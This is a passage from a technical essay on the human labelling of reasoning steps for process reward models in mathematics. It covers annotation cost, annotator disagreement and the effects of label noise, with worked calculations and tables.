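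Mathematicians may also share a general idea of proof and still apply it differently. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) found that mathematicians broadly agree on what people should say when asked what "proof" means. But in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to assess one specific proof and found widespread disagreement about its precision, intricacy, usefulness and beauty. Precision is the most likely of these to affect a step label, because an annotator who finds a step imprecise may decide that it is insufficiently justified. Beauty and usefulness matter less, unless annotators must also judge whether a step makes progress.

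Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, accept that no single level of detail suits every reader, since a short proof may be ideal for an expert but unhelpful to a student. They therefore treat correctness as a separate requirement and compare the style only of solutions that meet it. Correctness and style are harder to separate in step labelling, because an annotator's verdict on a step often depends on how much they will fill in themselves.

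Better record-keeping would help to separate the two causes. INSAIT's grading form has one box for graders who are unsure of their grade and another for solutions that need knowledge the grader doesn't have, which then go to someone else. According to the guide, a borderline mistake is a good reason to tick the first box, but not having read the whole solution is a bad one, and graders who have read carelessly should read again. The two boxes therefore separate doubts about the standard from gaps in expertise. Fang and colleagues collected confidence ratings and written justifications that could serve a similar purpose, but their agreement figures don't distinguish between kinds of disagreement.

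Paying three annotators to label each step and taking the majority vote removes most oversights, but it barely reduces disagreement over what counts as an error. If each annotator independently has a 10% chance of missing a clear mistake, a majority of three will miss it only about 3% of the time. But if a step leaves out a justification and 40% of qualified annotators would call it wrong, a majority of three will call it wrong about 35% of the time. Two such panels would agree on that step only 54% of the time, compared with 52% for two single annotators.

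## What step labels cost compared with checking the final answer

Majority votes and tie-breaking experts make step labels more expensive, because each extra annotator has to read the solution again. The total is easiest to add up in hours of human work. Suppose n people each spend t minutes reading a solution, reviewers spend another r minutes on it, and the project keeps a share s of the solutions it labels. It also spends F minutes in total on recruiting, testing and training annotators, and ends up with N usable solutions. The time per usable solution is then

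(n × t + r) / s + F / N

If three people read for ten minutes each, a reviewer takes another ten, and the project keeps 80% of its solutions, the first part of the formula comes to 40 / 0.8 = 50 minutes per kept solution. That is five times as long as one reading, not counting any screening. No project has published values for every term, but the records of the four main datasets include some of them.

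### Readings and hours in the four datasets

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions and kept about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They discarded labels collected for quality control and labels on solutions that a labeller could not finish. The training set therefore excluded about 26% of the labels, and OpenAI paid for roughly 1.35 labelled solutions for each one it used.

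Quality control took up a lot of each labeller's time. Someone who passed the screening test and stayed for all ten rounds would have labelled 130 to 230 solutions used only to test the labeller. Labellers also spent time on solutions they abandoned because the problem was broken, the work was taking too long, or the instructions were unclear.

The released data include the time spent on each solution, but OpenAI did not report an average, and nobody seems to have published one since. In the sample record about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, the labeller took 278 seconds and stopped at the third step. The labeller rated seven candidate steps in that time, including four alternatives to the third step, which works out to about 40 seconds each. If 278 seconds were typical, the whole project would have taken about 7,850 hours, or a little over six minutes per usable solution.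 But this is a single record chosen by OpenAI to explain the file format, so the true total could be very different.

DeepMind's project was much smaller. Uesato and colleagues had annotators read three solutions to each of 675 problems, and had a fifth of the solutions read twice. That makes about 2,430 readings for the 1,560 solutions they kept, or 1.6 readings each. The entry test added 364 readings, since 91 candidates each labelled four solutions, and the project eventually relied on only 17 of the candidates. Uesato and colleagues write that they worked with a single set of problems because recruiting annotators with the necessary expertise "imposes a large up-front cost".

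Testing the finished models took more reading than training the PRM. To estimate trace error rates, annotators checked 200 solutions from each of ten models, which took 4,000 readings if two people read every solution. A program can measure final-answer accuracy, but people must read new solutions to estimate the trace error rate of each new model.

ProcessBench required far more readings per solution, because Zheng and colleagues wanted three matching results for each one. Of the solutions they kept, about 66% needed three experts, 19% needed four and 15% needed five. They also discarded about 30% of all solutions, which is 0.3 / 0.7 or 0.43 discarded solutions for each one kept. If every discarded solution had five readings, the calculation is:

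Kept solutions: 0.66 × 3 + 0.19 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 ≈ 3.5 readings

Discarded solutions: 0.43 × 5 ≈ 2.1 readings

Total per kept solution: about 5.6 readings

The estimate of 5.6 readings per solution may be slightly too high. For example, if the first four experts all gave different results, a fifth could not have produced three that matched, so there was no need to ask one. At that rate, the benchmark's 3,400 solutions took about 19,000 readings by people with doctoral-level knowledge.

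Difficulty had only a moderate effect on the number of readings. Among the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, correct solutions to GSM8K problems needed an average of 3.0 readings and faulty solutions to Omni-MATH problems needed 3.8. Harder problems probably raise the cost more by slowing each reading than by requiring extra readings, but ProcessBench does not include reading times.

Hard2Verify reports how long its step labels took. Pandit and colleagues used 52 annotators from a company called Turing, 35 of them with at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One annotator graded each solution, and three rounds of review followed. Grading took 90 minutes on average and review took 63, and the longest solution took up to four hours. At those averages, 200 solutions take 510 hours. This matches the "over 500 hours" that Pandit and colleagues report for the whole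 project, so the 63 minutes seem to cover all three rounds of review together.

The dataset has 1,860 steps, so the average step took about 16 minutes, or about 10 without the review. Labelling took this long even though annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, Python, mathematical software and language models. The total may also leave out some of the researchers' own work. Before the main annotation, the researchers labelled three solutions by hand, went through samples with the annotators and revised the instructions. They then spot-checked each batch as it arrived.

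| Dataset | Usable solutions | Readings per usable solution | Published human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's GSM8K labels | 1,560 | about 1.6 | none |
| PRM800K | about 75,000 | about 1.4 | 278 seconds in one sample record |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 | about 5.6 | none |
| Hard2Verify | 200 | one grading and three rounds of review | 153 minutes per solution |

No single figure can represent the cost of a step label, because the datasets differ too much in difficulty and procedure. Reading a solution takes a few minutes for a competition problem with a short answer, but can take an hour and a half for an olympiad proof.

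### Pay

Papers report the hours spent on labeling more often than the money. DeepMind's policy is to pay participants at least the living wage where they live, but Uesato and colleagues do not give a pay rate. The papers on PRM800K, ProcessBench and Hard2Verify do not give one either.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduces a benchmark of long model-written solutions. The first limitation it lists is that the dataset was expensive to build and annotate, which makes it hard to enlarge.

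*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares the cost of language models with that of human experts, puts the rate for basic maths tasks on freelance platforms at $10 to $20 an hour. It estimates that an expert would solve about five MATH problems in an hour for about $50, and it assumes a rate of $100 an hour for graduate-level science questions. These figures are for solving problems, not checking solutions. A labeller who has the answer may be quicker than someone starting from scratch, but has to follow a method that someone else chose.

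At $50 to $100 an hour, labelling one Hard2Verify solution would cost roughly $130 to $255, and labelling the whole dataset of 200 would cost $25,500 to $51,000. That is affordable for a test set, but a training set the size of PRM800K would need about 190,000 hours of work at the same pace. This is one reason researchers use machine labels. The Epic50k dataset, for example, took four GPUs about 260 hours, according to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025).

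### Checking the answer by program

Checking a final answer costs almost nothing per solution. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so Uesato and colleagues could check whether the model's answer exactly matched the text of the reference answer. MATH answers can also be fractions or formulas. OpenAI's program for checking them puts both answers into a standard form, then uses algebra software to test whether they are equal.

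The main expense in checking final answers is the reference answer, which someone has to work out once for each problem. *Cost-of-Pass* estimates that an expert would need about 12 minutes and $10 to solve a MATH problem. If a model then writes 100 solutions to that problem, the reference answer takes about 7 seconds of human time and costs 10 cents per solution. Researchers often pay nothing for it, because competition problems and textbook exercises usually come with answers.

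A reward model trained on final-answer checks can use far more data than one trained on human step labels. Lightman and colleagues trained their large ORM on 100 solutions per problem, a training set more than ten times the size of PRM800K. With 12,000 problems, that would be 1.2 million solutions. Even at one minute per solution, one person would need 20,000 hours to read them, or about ten years of full-time work.

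Checking final answers with a program is cheap, but its mistakes can waste expensive labour. OpenAI's program is deliberately strict and sometimes rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. Some correct solutions therefore went to labellers, although OpenAI meant to send them mostly solutions with wrong answers. The opposite problem, false-positive solutions, affects the quality of the labels more than their price.

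Uesato and colleagues also compare how much human-written text each kind of training needs. Their model trained on final answers used 1 to 4 tokens of supervision per question, enough to write a whole number, while the model trained to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions used hundreds. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3% respectively, so anyone who only needed correct answers could get nearly the same accuracy with far less human-written text.

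This count doesn't measure the cost of step labels, because it compares an answer with a solution that a person wrote out in full. Under first-error labelling, the annotator's response can also be a single token, such as "4" for the fourth step. Most of the cost comes from reading the solution first. An annotator may need 90 minutes to decide between "4" and "none", while a program can compare two final answers in a fraction of a second.

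### Proofs and the argument for equal cost

The comparison so far assumes that a program can check the final answer. Lightman and colleagues argue that when no program can, a person judging a whole solution has to look for its first mistake anyway, so process supervision costs about as much as outcome supervision. Proofs are the obvious place to test this argument, because the task is to establish a given statement and there is no final answer to check.

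*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) fits the first part of the argument, that a whole-proof verdict needs a careful human reader. For this corpus, 13 judges marked 5,062 model-written proofs for 1,010 competition problems as correct or incorrect. All the judges were former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it. One of them coordinated the work, and a developer maintained the grading software and fixed issues as the judges reported them. Outcome labels for these proofs needed the kind of expertise and organisation that step labels need.

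The judges also had to justify each verdict in writing and could attach comments to particular sentences. A judge who explains why a proof fails has usually already found a mistake, so recording where it occurs would take only a few more seconds. A correct proof requires no extra work, because the judge must read to the end for either kind of label.

Rejecting a proof can take less work than labeling its first error. Suppose a model claims to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive whole number n. A reader who tries n = 41 gets 41 × 43, which is not prime, and can reject the proof without reading any of its steps. To label the first error, the same reader would have to confirm that every step before it is sound. Rejection also takes less work when a proof has an obvious error near the end and a subtle one near the beginning, since either is enough to reject it.

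The position of the first error is also harder to agree on. In the textbook study by Fang and colleagues, two experts agreed on whether to accept an answer about 89% of the time, but gave the same result, including the location of any error, for only about 68% of answers. If a project had two experts read every proof and called in a third when they disagreed, it would need about 2.1 readings per proof for verdicts and 2.3 for first errors, only about a tenth more. However, the third expert might choose yet another step and leave the location unsettled.

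So the argument largely holds for first-error labels, because locating the error adds some work to judging a proof, but probably not much. The argument is weaker for datasets that label every step. Hard2Verify's annotators had to check the remaining steps after the first mistake and decide which ones depended on it. Of the 72 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4, 68 contained at least one mistake.

The available times suggest that this extra work could be substantial. Dekoninck and colleagues built their dataset in four weeks and had about a tenth of the proofs graded twice, so the judges made roughly 5,570 gradings. Each grading took about 22 minutes on average if all 13 judges worked 40 hours a week, and less if some worked part-time. The first reading of a Hard2Verify solution took 90 minutes.

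Not all of that difference comes from step labelling. Both projects used problems from olympiads and from the Putnam, a competition for university students, but Dekoninck and colleagues also included many easier national competitions, and their judges could skip proofs they found too convoluted. After several hundred gradings, the judges also received summaries in which OpenAI's o4-mini model pointed out possible gaps without giving a verdict. The judges reported that these summaries made them considerably more efficient, and Dekoninck and colleagues found no sign that the judges' verdicts moved closer to o4-mini's own. None of these projects ran a fair test of the argument, which would have the same people judge some proofs as a whole and label others step by step, with the time recorded for both.

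Lightman and colleagues also assume that a person has to judge whether a whole solution is correct. That is less certain now. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open-weight models match frontier models at marking proofs right or wrong, at 1–10% of the cost. If researchers accept such verdicts as outcome labels, human step labels will again be much more expensive than outcome labels, even for proofs.

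### Choosing which solutions to label

A project can also save money by having annotators label only the solutions that will improve the PRM most. OpenAI looked for what Lightman and colleagues call convincing wrong-answer solutions, which have a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. Each must contain a mistake that the PRM failed to penalise, so labelling that mistake corrects the PRM directly. Paying someone to find an obvious error that the PRM already scores low adds little.

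In each of the ten rounds of the second phase, OpenAI generated many solutions per problem and removed most of those with correct answers. It ranked the rest with its best PRM and sent the highest-scoring ones to labellers. It then retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far and used it to choose solutions for the next round.

Human labels were too expensive for a full test of this method, so Lightman and colleagues tested it with labels from a model. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. From these they chose training sets of different sizes. In each set, 80% were the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of the remaining solutions, right or wrong. Their large PRM, trained on PRM800K, then labelled the chosen solutions. They trained new small PRMs on these labels and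 compared them with PRMs trained on randomly chosen solutions.

Lightman and colleagues measured how often each PRM picked a solution with the right final answer from 500 candidates. They fitted a line to each method's results and estimated from the slopes that selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient, meaning a PRM trained on selected solutions needed about 38% as many to reach the same accuracy. If this also held for human labels, OpenAI would have needed about 195,000 randomly chosen solutions to match the 75,000 in PRM800K.

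The saving in human work might not be as large, for several reasons. A model can label a subtle mistake as quickly as an obvious one, but a person may need much longer. If convincing solutions take labellers twice as long to read as random ones, the gain per hour of work falls from 2.6 to 1.3. People are also more likely to overlook mistakes in convincing solutions, and the experiment could not measure the effect of this. The large PRM had learned mostly from convincing wrong-answer solutions, so it may have labelled these more accurately than random ones, which would exaggerate the benefit of selection.

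The experiment kept the same selector throughout, whereas OpenAI retrained its PRM after every round when it worked with human labellers. When Lightman and colleagues tried retraining the selector in the experiment too, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting PRMs were no better. The gain may also shrink in large datasets. With 200 selected solutions per problem, a fifth of the available pool, the PRM did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because the solutions were no longer varied enough.

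Uesato and colleagues used a simpler method, selecting by problem. Because their annotation budget was limited, they collected labels only for problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. Annotators read three solutions to each problem, and these still included both right and wrong solutions.

Both methods use the cheap final-answer check to decide where to spend expensive human time. OpenAI's labellers therefore saw few solutions with a correct final answer, which gave them little chance to find false-positive solutions.

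Proofs have no final answer that a program can check to narrow down which ones to annotate. A PRM can rank proofs by score, but no simple program can pick out the high-scoring ones that are wrong, and annotators may spend hours confirming that a convincing proof is correct. Dekoninck and colleagues could only roughly control the mix of correct and incorrect proofs, by choosing competitions where they expected models to succeed about half the time. When early results showed models solving about 65% of the national-level problems, they added more problems from international competitions. In the end, 43% of the proofs were correct.

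## What wrong labels do to a trained reward model

With a fixed labelling budget, a project can have annotators read many solutions once or fewer solutions several times. The better choice depends on what kind of mistakes the annotators make, because some average out as the training set grows, while a PRM learns others as if they were correct.

### Four ways a label can be wrong

A missed error is an incorrect step that an annotator labels as correct, and a false alarm is a correct step labeled as incorrect. A misplaced first error occurs when the annotator knows that a solution is wrong but marks the wrong step as the first error.

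Labeling instructions can also produce wrong labels. Under PRM800K's instructions, a step is Bad if it takes pencil and paper to check, so some correct steps get a negative label. Those labels are wrong if the PRM is meant to find incorrect steps.

Whether an error averages out depends mainly on how often annotators make it on steps of the same kind. If they mislabel 10% of such steps, a PRM trained on enough examples will usually score these steps correctly, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. If they mislabel 60%, more data only increases the PRM's confidence in the wrong label.

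| Error | Effect of more data |
|---|---|
| Occasional slips on steps that annotators usually judge correctly | Averages out |
| First errors marked sometimes too early and sometimes too late | Mostly averages out, but over solutions rather than steps |
| A subtle kind of error that most annotators overlook | The PRM learns to accept it |
| True steps marked wrong because of an instruction | The PRM learns the instruction |

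### Random flips and the data they cost

The simplest mathematical model of label noise assumes that each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, derives its main consequence in a few lines. Suppose a PRM misjudges a share R of all steps. It disagrees with a label either because the label is right and the PRM is wrong, or because the label has flipped and the PRM is right. The total share of disagreements is

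D = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a PRM that misjudges 5% of steps disagrees with 14% of the labels, and one that misjudges 15% disagrees with 22%. The better PRM still scores better, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8. In general, flipping a fraction η of the labels multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η.

A smaller gap takes more data to detect. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap 0.8 times as wide needs 1/0.8² times as many. Diochnos proves a theorem by Angluin and Laird that makes this precise. Suppose training chooses among H candidate rules. To find a rule with an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

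m ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

labelled examples. If researchers know only an upper limit on the noise, they use that limit for η.

| Labels flipped | Signal left | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |

The amount of data given by the theorem is sufficient but may be more than necessary. However, *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², even for learners that receive their examples as quantum states. A better training method therefore can't remove this factor in general.

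The theorem assumes the flips are independent of each other and of the steps' content. It also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates and that training finds the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. PRM training meets these conditions only loosely, so the figures in the table are rough guides. By those figures, a dataset of 75,000 solutions, the size of PRM800K, would be equivalent to about 48,000 cleanly labelled solutions at 10% noise and 27,000 at 20%.

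The formula can also help in deciding how to spend a labelling budget. If single readers make random errors on 20% of labels, a majority vote of three readers reduces the error rate to about 10%. The project then needs 1.6 times as much data as with clean labels, instead of 2.8 times. But each solution is read three times, so the project needs 4.8 times as many readings as with clean labels from single readers, compared with 2.8 times if each solution is read once. Reading more solutions once is therefore cheaper, as long as errors are random and there are plenty of solutions to label.

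This doesn't apply to a test set, where researchers need each label to be right because they score the model against it. For their validation set, Uesato and colleagues added duplicate labelling and settled the annotators' disagreements themselves.

### Scores that more data does not correct

Even when random flips leave a PRM's verdicts unchanged, they distort its scores. The usual training loss is lowest when the PRM's score for a step equals the probability that annotators mark it correct. If q is the true probability that a step is correct, training on noisy labels pushes the score towards

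(1 − 2η)q + η

With 10% label noise, the reward model should give a certainly correct step a score of 0.90 and a certainly wrong step a score of 0.10, however large the dataset. Both scores are still on the correct side of 0.5, so the noise doesn't change whether the model judges a single step correct or wrong.

Multiplying the step scores can change the ranking of whole solutions, though. A flawless 30-step solution would score 0.90³⁰, or about 0.04. A five-step solution with one clear error would score 0.90⁴ × 0.10, or about 0.07, and rank higher. Using the lowest step score instead would rank them correctly, at 0.90 and 0.10.

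Random flips also make training less stable. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, analyse how they affect the gradient, the correction that each labelled step makes to the model during training. They consider an ideal PRM that already gives every step its true probability q. The average squared size of the correction is proportional to

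- q(1 − q) with clean labels
- (1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η with noisy labels.

Suppose a process reward model (PRM) accurately predicts that a step has a 98% chance of being correct. Flipping 10% of labels at random raises the expected squared difference between the prediction and the label from about 0.02 to 0.11, a nearly sixfold increase. If the predicted chance is 50%, the expected squared difference stays at 0.25. Label noise therefore increases this difference most on steps that the PRM already judges with confidence.

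Li and colleagues treat the term with q(1 − q) as the useful signal and η as noise. The useful term vanishes at η = 25%, but labels with that much random noise still have some value. The formula gives the size of the corrections, not their average direction, and the labels still keep half their signal by Diochnos's measure.

Their experiments used rollout labels on problems with images, so the results may not carry over to human labels on written mathematics. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A PRM trained on all 565,000 solutions scored 65.1, and one trained on a random quarter of them scored 63.4. A PRM trained on only a tenth, chosen for solutions that mixed correct and wrong steps and had reliable positive labels, scored 65.5. They conclude that noisy gradients limited training more than a shortage of data. If the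 same holds for human labels, a project that already has a large dataset may gain little from adding more labels of the same quality.

### Small error rates in long solutions

A small error rate per step can mean a large error rate per solution. If annotators wrongly mark a fraction f of correct steps as incorrect, independently for each step, they label every step of a correct n-step solution as correct with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The full PRM800K release has about 11 step labels per solution, and recent models often write much longer solutions.

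| False alarms per step | Flawless 11-step solution labelled entirely correct | Flawless 30-step solution labelled entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 2% | 80% | 55% |
| 5% | 57% | 21% |

False alarms do further damage if annotators stop at the first step they mark wrong. Suppose a solution's only mistake is in step 11, and annotators wrongly reject 2% of sound steps. An annotator would get through the ten sound steps without objecting about 82% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, the annotator would mark a sound step wrong and never reach the real mistake.

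Under DeepMind's rule, which marks every step from the first major mistake onwards as wrong, one bad decision can flip several labels. Suppose the first mistake in a ten-step solution is in step 3, but the annotator marks step 8:

| Steps | Correct labels | Labels recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | correct | correct |
| 3–7 | wrong | correct |
| 8–10 | wrong | wrong |

Half of the labels are wrong, although the annotator was right that the solution fails. The number of flipped labels equals the distance between the true first error and the marked one. If the annotator had missed the mistake, eight labels would have flipped. Under PRM800K's rule, marking step 8 would produce only one plainly false label, on step 3. But the annotator would also label steps 4 to 8, when they should have stopped at step 3.

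These errors average out more slowly than the formula for independent flips predicts, because DeepMind's annotators made only about one decision for every six labels. When a decision is wrong, the labels that follow from it are wrong together, so the number of independent observations is much closer to the number of solutions than to the number of labels.

Errors also build up when a trained PRM scores a solution. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* that when a solution's score is the product of its step scores, the expected squared error in the logarithm of that score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that the step scores have at least some minimum error on average and that errors in neighbouring steps do not largely cancel. It does not directly cover PRMs that score a solution by its lowest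 step score, as the PRMs in the paper's experiments did.

### Flipping PRM800K's labels on purpose

Lee and colleagues also measured the effect of label noise by deliberately corrupting PRM800K. They varied the share of training examples they corrupted and the probability that each step label in those examples would flip. For example, flipping 20% of the labels in half of the examples changes about 10% of all labels. They trained PRMs from two language models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

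Lee and colleagues compared the F1 scores of two kinds of PRM at judging whether solutions to grade-school problems from ProcessBench had the right final answer. One kind is a classifier that reads a solution and returns a score for each step. The other is a generative PRM, which writes out its own check of the solution and gives a verdict on each step as it goes.

The classifier was highly sensitive to the flipped labels, while the generative PRM was more robust. Lee and colleagues relate this robustness to reports that, when a model has memorised mathematics problems, random label noise can act as a regulariser, which keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. The paper they cite is about a rather different situation, reinforcement learning on test problems that had leaked into a model's training data.

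The way they built the training data suggests a simpler explanation. To train the generative PRM, they had another language model, QwQ-32B, write checks of PRM800K solutions, and kept a check only if its verdicts matched the dataset's labels up to the first error. If they flipped labels before this filtering, a competent check would usually contradict a flipped label and be discarded. Much of the noise would then never have reached the generative PRM, while the classifier trained on every flipped label it was given.

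Stopping training at the first step labelled wrong may also have harmed the classifier. Suppose each label in a flawless 11-step solution has a 10% chance of being flipped. About 69% of such solutions would then contain at least one false "wrong" label, and the classifier would not train on any of the steps after it. The damage would be smaller if the same amount of noise were concentrated in fewer solutions. If 20% of labels were flipped in half of the solutions and none in the other half, about 54% of flawless 11-step solutions would have no false labels, compared with 31% when the noise is spread evenly.

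The test was fairly narrow because it used grade-school problems, which have short solutions, and checked only whether the final answer was right. A PRM could do well on this test and still place the first error in the wrong step. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier needs clean step labels, but weaker evidence that writing out the reasoning by itself makes a PRM robust.

### How human errors differ from random flips

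*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey of the theory of learning from examples, describes random label flips as "relatively benign" compared with other kinds of noise. Random flips are equally likely to affect any step, whereas human annotators rarely mislabel a line like 2 + 2 = 4 but often disagree about a doubtful appeal to a theorem.

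Diochnos points out that experts may find some examples harder to label than others, and that a realistic model should let the noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong, vary between examples. If this rate is below one half for every kind of step, the true rule still agrees with the labels more often than any other rule does. If more than half the labels are wrong for some kind of step, the rule that best fits the labels is wrong about those steps.

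Suppose 10% of all steps are correct but hard to check, and annotators mark 60% of these wrong. Then 6% of all labels are mistaken, but a PRM that treats these steps as one group will learn to reject all of them and misjudge 10% of steps, however much data it receives. If the same number of mistakes were scattered at random, about 1.3 times as much data would make up for them. Diochnos proves a similar result for an adversary who flips just over half the labels in selected groups of examples. An adversary who can flip slightly more than 5% of all labels can force an error rate of at least 10%. Instructing annotators to mark hard-to-check steps wrong has the same effect without an adversary.

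Annotators may also miss errors more often than they raise false alarms. Suppose they overlook 60% of a certain kind of mistake but wrongly flag only 2% of sound steps. A PRM would learn to score the mistaken steps at about 0.60 and the sound ones at about 0.98. Both would pass a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.8 would separate them. Such a threshold exists as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%, which is the condition Diochnos gives for this type of noise. Researchers would still need some carefully checked labels to find it.

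Random flips probably exaggerate the harm from absurd labels on obvious steps, since human annotators seldom make such mistakes. They probably also understate the harm from repeated errors, because human errors tend to recur on the same kinds of step, giving a PRM a consistent pattern to learn that random flips lack. Repeated errors matter for PRM800K because OpenAI chose solutions with mistakes that its PRM had missed, and labellers probably missed some of them too.

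Bias in labeling instructions can also spread to other datasets when the instructions are reused. *VersaPRM* used a language model to label solutions in 14 subjects, with definitions based on those of PRM800K. The prompt, which Lee and colleagues reproduce, includes an instruction to mark a step BAD if verifying it takes extensive effort. The resulting training set contains about 84,000 solutions, labeled under the same rule in subjects including algebra, law and medicine.

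### Cleaning PRM800K

In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to remove mistaken human labels by checking them against a model's judgments. They were building a PRM that distinguishes mathematical errors from inconsistencies with the problem or earlier steps. They accepted PRM800K's positive and neutral labels as evidence that a step contains no error. For each step that a person had marked −1, they asked a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model whether the mathematics was right, whether the step was consistent, and whether it was correct and useful overall. If the model answered yes to all three, they dropped the sample.

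This filter can remove false alarms, including some Bad labels that labellers gave to correct steps because the steps were hard to check. It can't find missed errors, because the model never rechecks the positive labels. It may also remove some of the best labels in the dataset, where a labeller found a subtle mistake that the model missed.

Trained only on the PRM800K part of their data, their PRM reached an average F1 of 65.2 on ProcessBench, while an earlier PRM of similar size, also trained on PRM800K, scored 58.5. Apart from the filtering, the two PRMs also differ in how they score a step. The new one first looks for the two types of error and then uses the results to score the step. On PRMBench, another test of error detection, the new PRM scored 65.0 and the earlier one 58.3. A version of the new PRM that did not predict these subtasks separately still scored 64.4, so the two-stage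 method explains little of the gain on that test. The filter, the additional labels for error types and other differences in training may all have contributed.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) also relies on agreement between people and a model. It trained a generative PRM on the roughly 65,000 written checks whose verdicts matched the step labels. A second version used the roughly 128,000 checks whose final verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. The PRM trained on the smaller set was substantially better at guiding a search for solutions. This kind of filtering usually keeps a mistaken label out of training unless the model makes the same mistake, but it doesn't correct the label.

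Requiring agreement on every step can also remove too many long solutions, because they have more steps to disagree on. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with machine-labelled solutions in 14 subjects, 28% of checks survived when the step verdicts had to match, compared with 51% when only the final verdict had to match. The remaining solutions were noticeably shorter than those in the test set. On PRM800K, however, the same filtering brought the lengths closer to the test set's, so the problem depends on the data.

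Discarding data can cancel out most of the benefit of a good filter. Under the formula for random flips, the value of a dataset is proportional to its size times (1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate. A filter that removes 20% of the solutions and halves the noise from 10% to 5% barely raises that value, from 0.80² = 0.64 to 0.80 × 0.90² = 0.65. Filtering is more worthwhile when it removes consistent errors, because more data would not correct those.

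Most recent methods for training PRMs on noisy labels, including *SCAN* (2025) and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), deal with rollout labels, whose errors have different causes from those in human labels. For human labels, having an expert recheck the suspicious ones is more careful than filtering them automatically. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) tested using language models to find suspicious labels in crowd workers' ratings of text summaries. Where the models disagreed with the crowd workers, experts usually agreed with the models, especially when the models were more confident. Crowd workers' ratings are probably easier to improve on than the labels of OpenAI's screened annotators. Still, a project could have a mathematician reread the steps where a model confidently disagrees with the human label, so that a correct label isn't automatically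 removed when only the labeller noticed a subtle mistake.

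## How label noise blurs the measured gap between process and outcome supervision

Label noise can enter a comparison of process and outcome supervision through the step labels used to train the PRM, the answer labels used to train the ORM, and the scoring of the results, if people do it. Errors in either set of training labels handicap the model trained on them, while random scoring errors make the two models look more alike than they are. Theoretical comparisons can leave this noise out. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), for example, compares the two kinds of supervision mathematically and defines step labels as the ground truth about each step.

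### Nine flawed solutions against seven

Uesato and colleagues trained a model to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and used either an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM) to pick one. The trace error rate, which is the share of solutions with correct final answers that contain flawed reasoning, was 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM. Two annotators checked 200 such correct-answer solutions for each system, so these rates amount to about nine flawed solutions with the ORM and seven with the PRM.

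Both figures are averages over the two annotators. The paper also gives a range for each, from the share of solutions that both annotators flagged to the share that at least one flagged. The range is 0.6% to 8.3% with the ORM (about 1 to 17 solutions) and 0.5% to 6.5% with the PRM (about 1 to 13). The annotators agreed on roughly one flawed solution per reward model and disagreed on roughly 15 others for the ORM and 12 for the PRM. For a third system, which had further reinforcement learning with the ORM, they flagged about 14 solutions between them and didn't agree on any.

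A gap of two solutions could easily be due to chance. If the 200 solutions are independent, the 0.9-point gap has a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 1.5 points. Other gaps in the same study are much larger. In the table, "most common answer" means the system returned a random solution with the answer that came up most often among the 96.

| Comparison (flawed solutions out of 200) | Average | Both annotators object | Either objects | Average gap in standard errors |
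|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on final answers v. on worked solutions, most common answer | 40 v. 23 | 16 v. 10 | 63 v. 36 | 2.9 |
| Training on worked solutions, most common answer v. ORM's pick | 23 v. 9 | 10 v. 1 | 36 v. 17 | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers v. on ORM scores, ORM's pick | 25 v. 11 | 4 v. 5 | 46 v. 17 | 3.2 |
| Training on worked solutions, ORM's pick v. PRM's pick | 9 v. 7 | 1 v. 1 | 17 v. 13 | 0.6 |

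On average, the first two differences are much larger than chance would explain, and their direction is the same however one counts. So training on final answers alone produced more flawed reasoning than training on worked solutions, and having a reward model choose the solution reduced it.

The third difference is less secure because it comes entirely from solutions that only one annotator flagged. Uesato and colleagues report that trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when reinforcement learning used the ORM's scores instead of final answers, and they cite this as evidence that an ORM can stand in for process feedback. If a flaw counts only when both annotators object, trace error rises slightly, from 2.1% to 2.6%.

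### How annotators' errors shrink a difference

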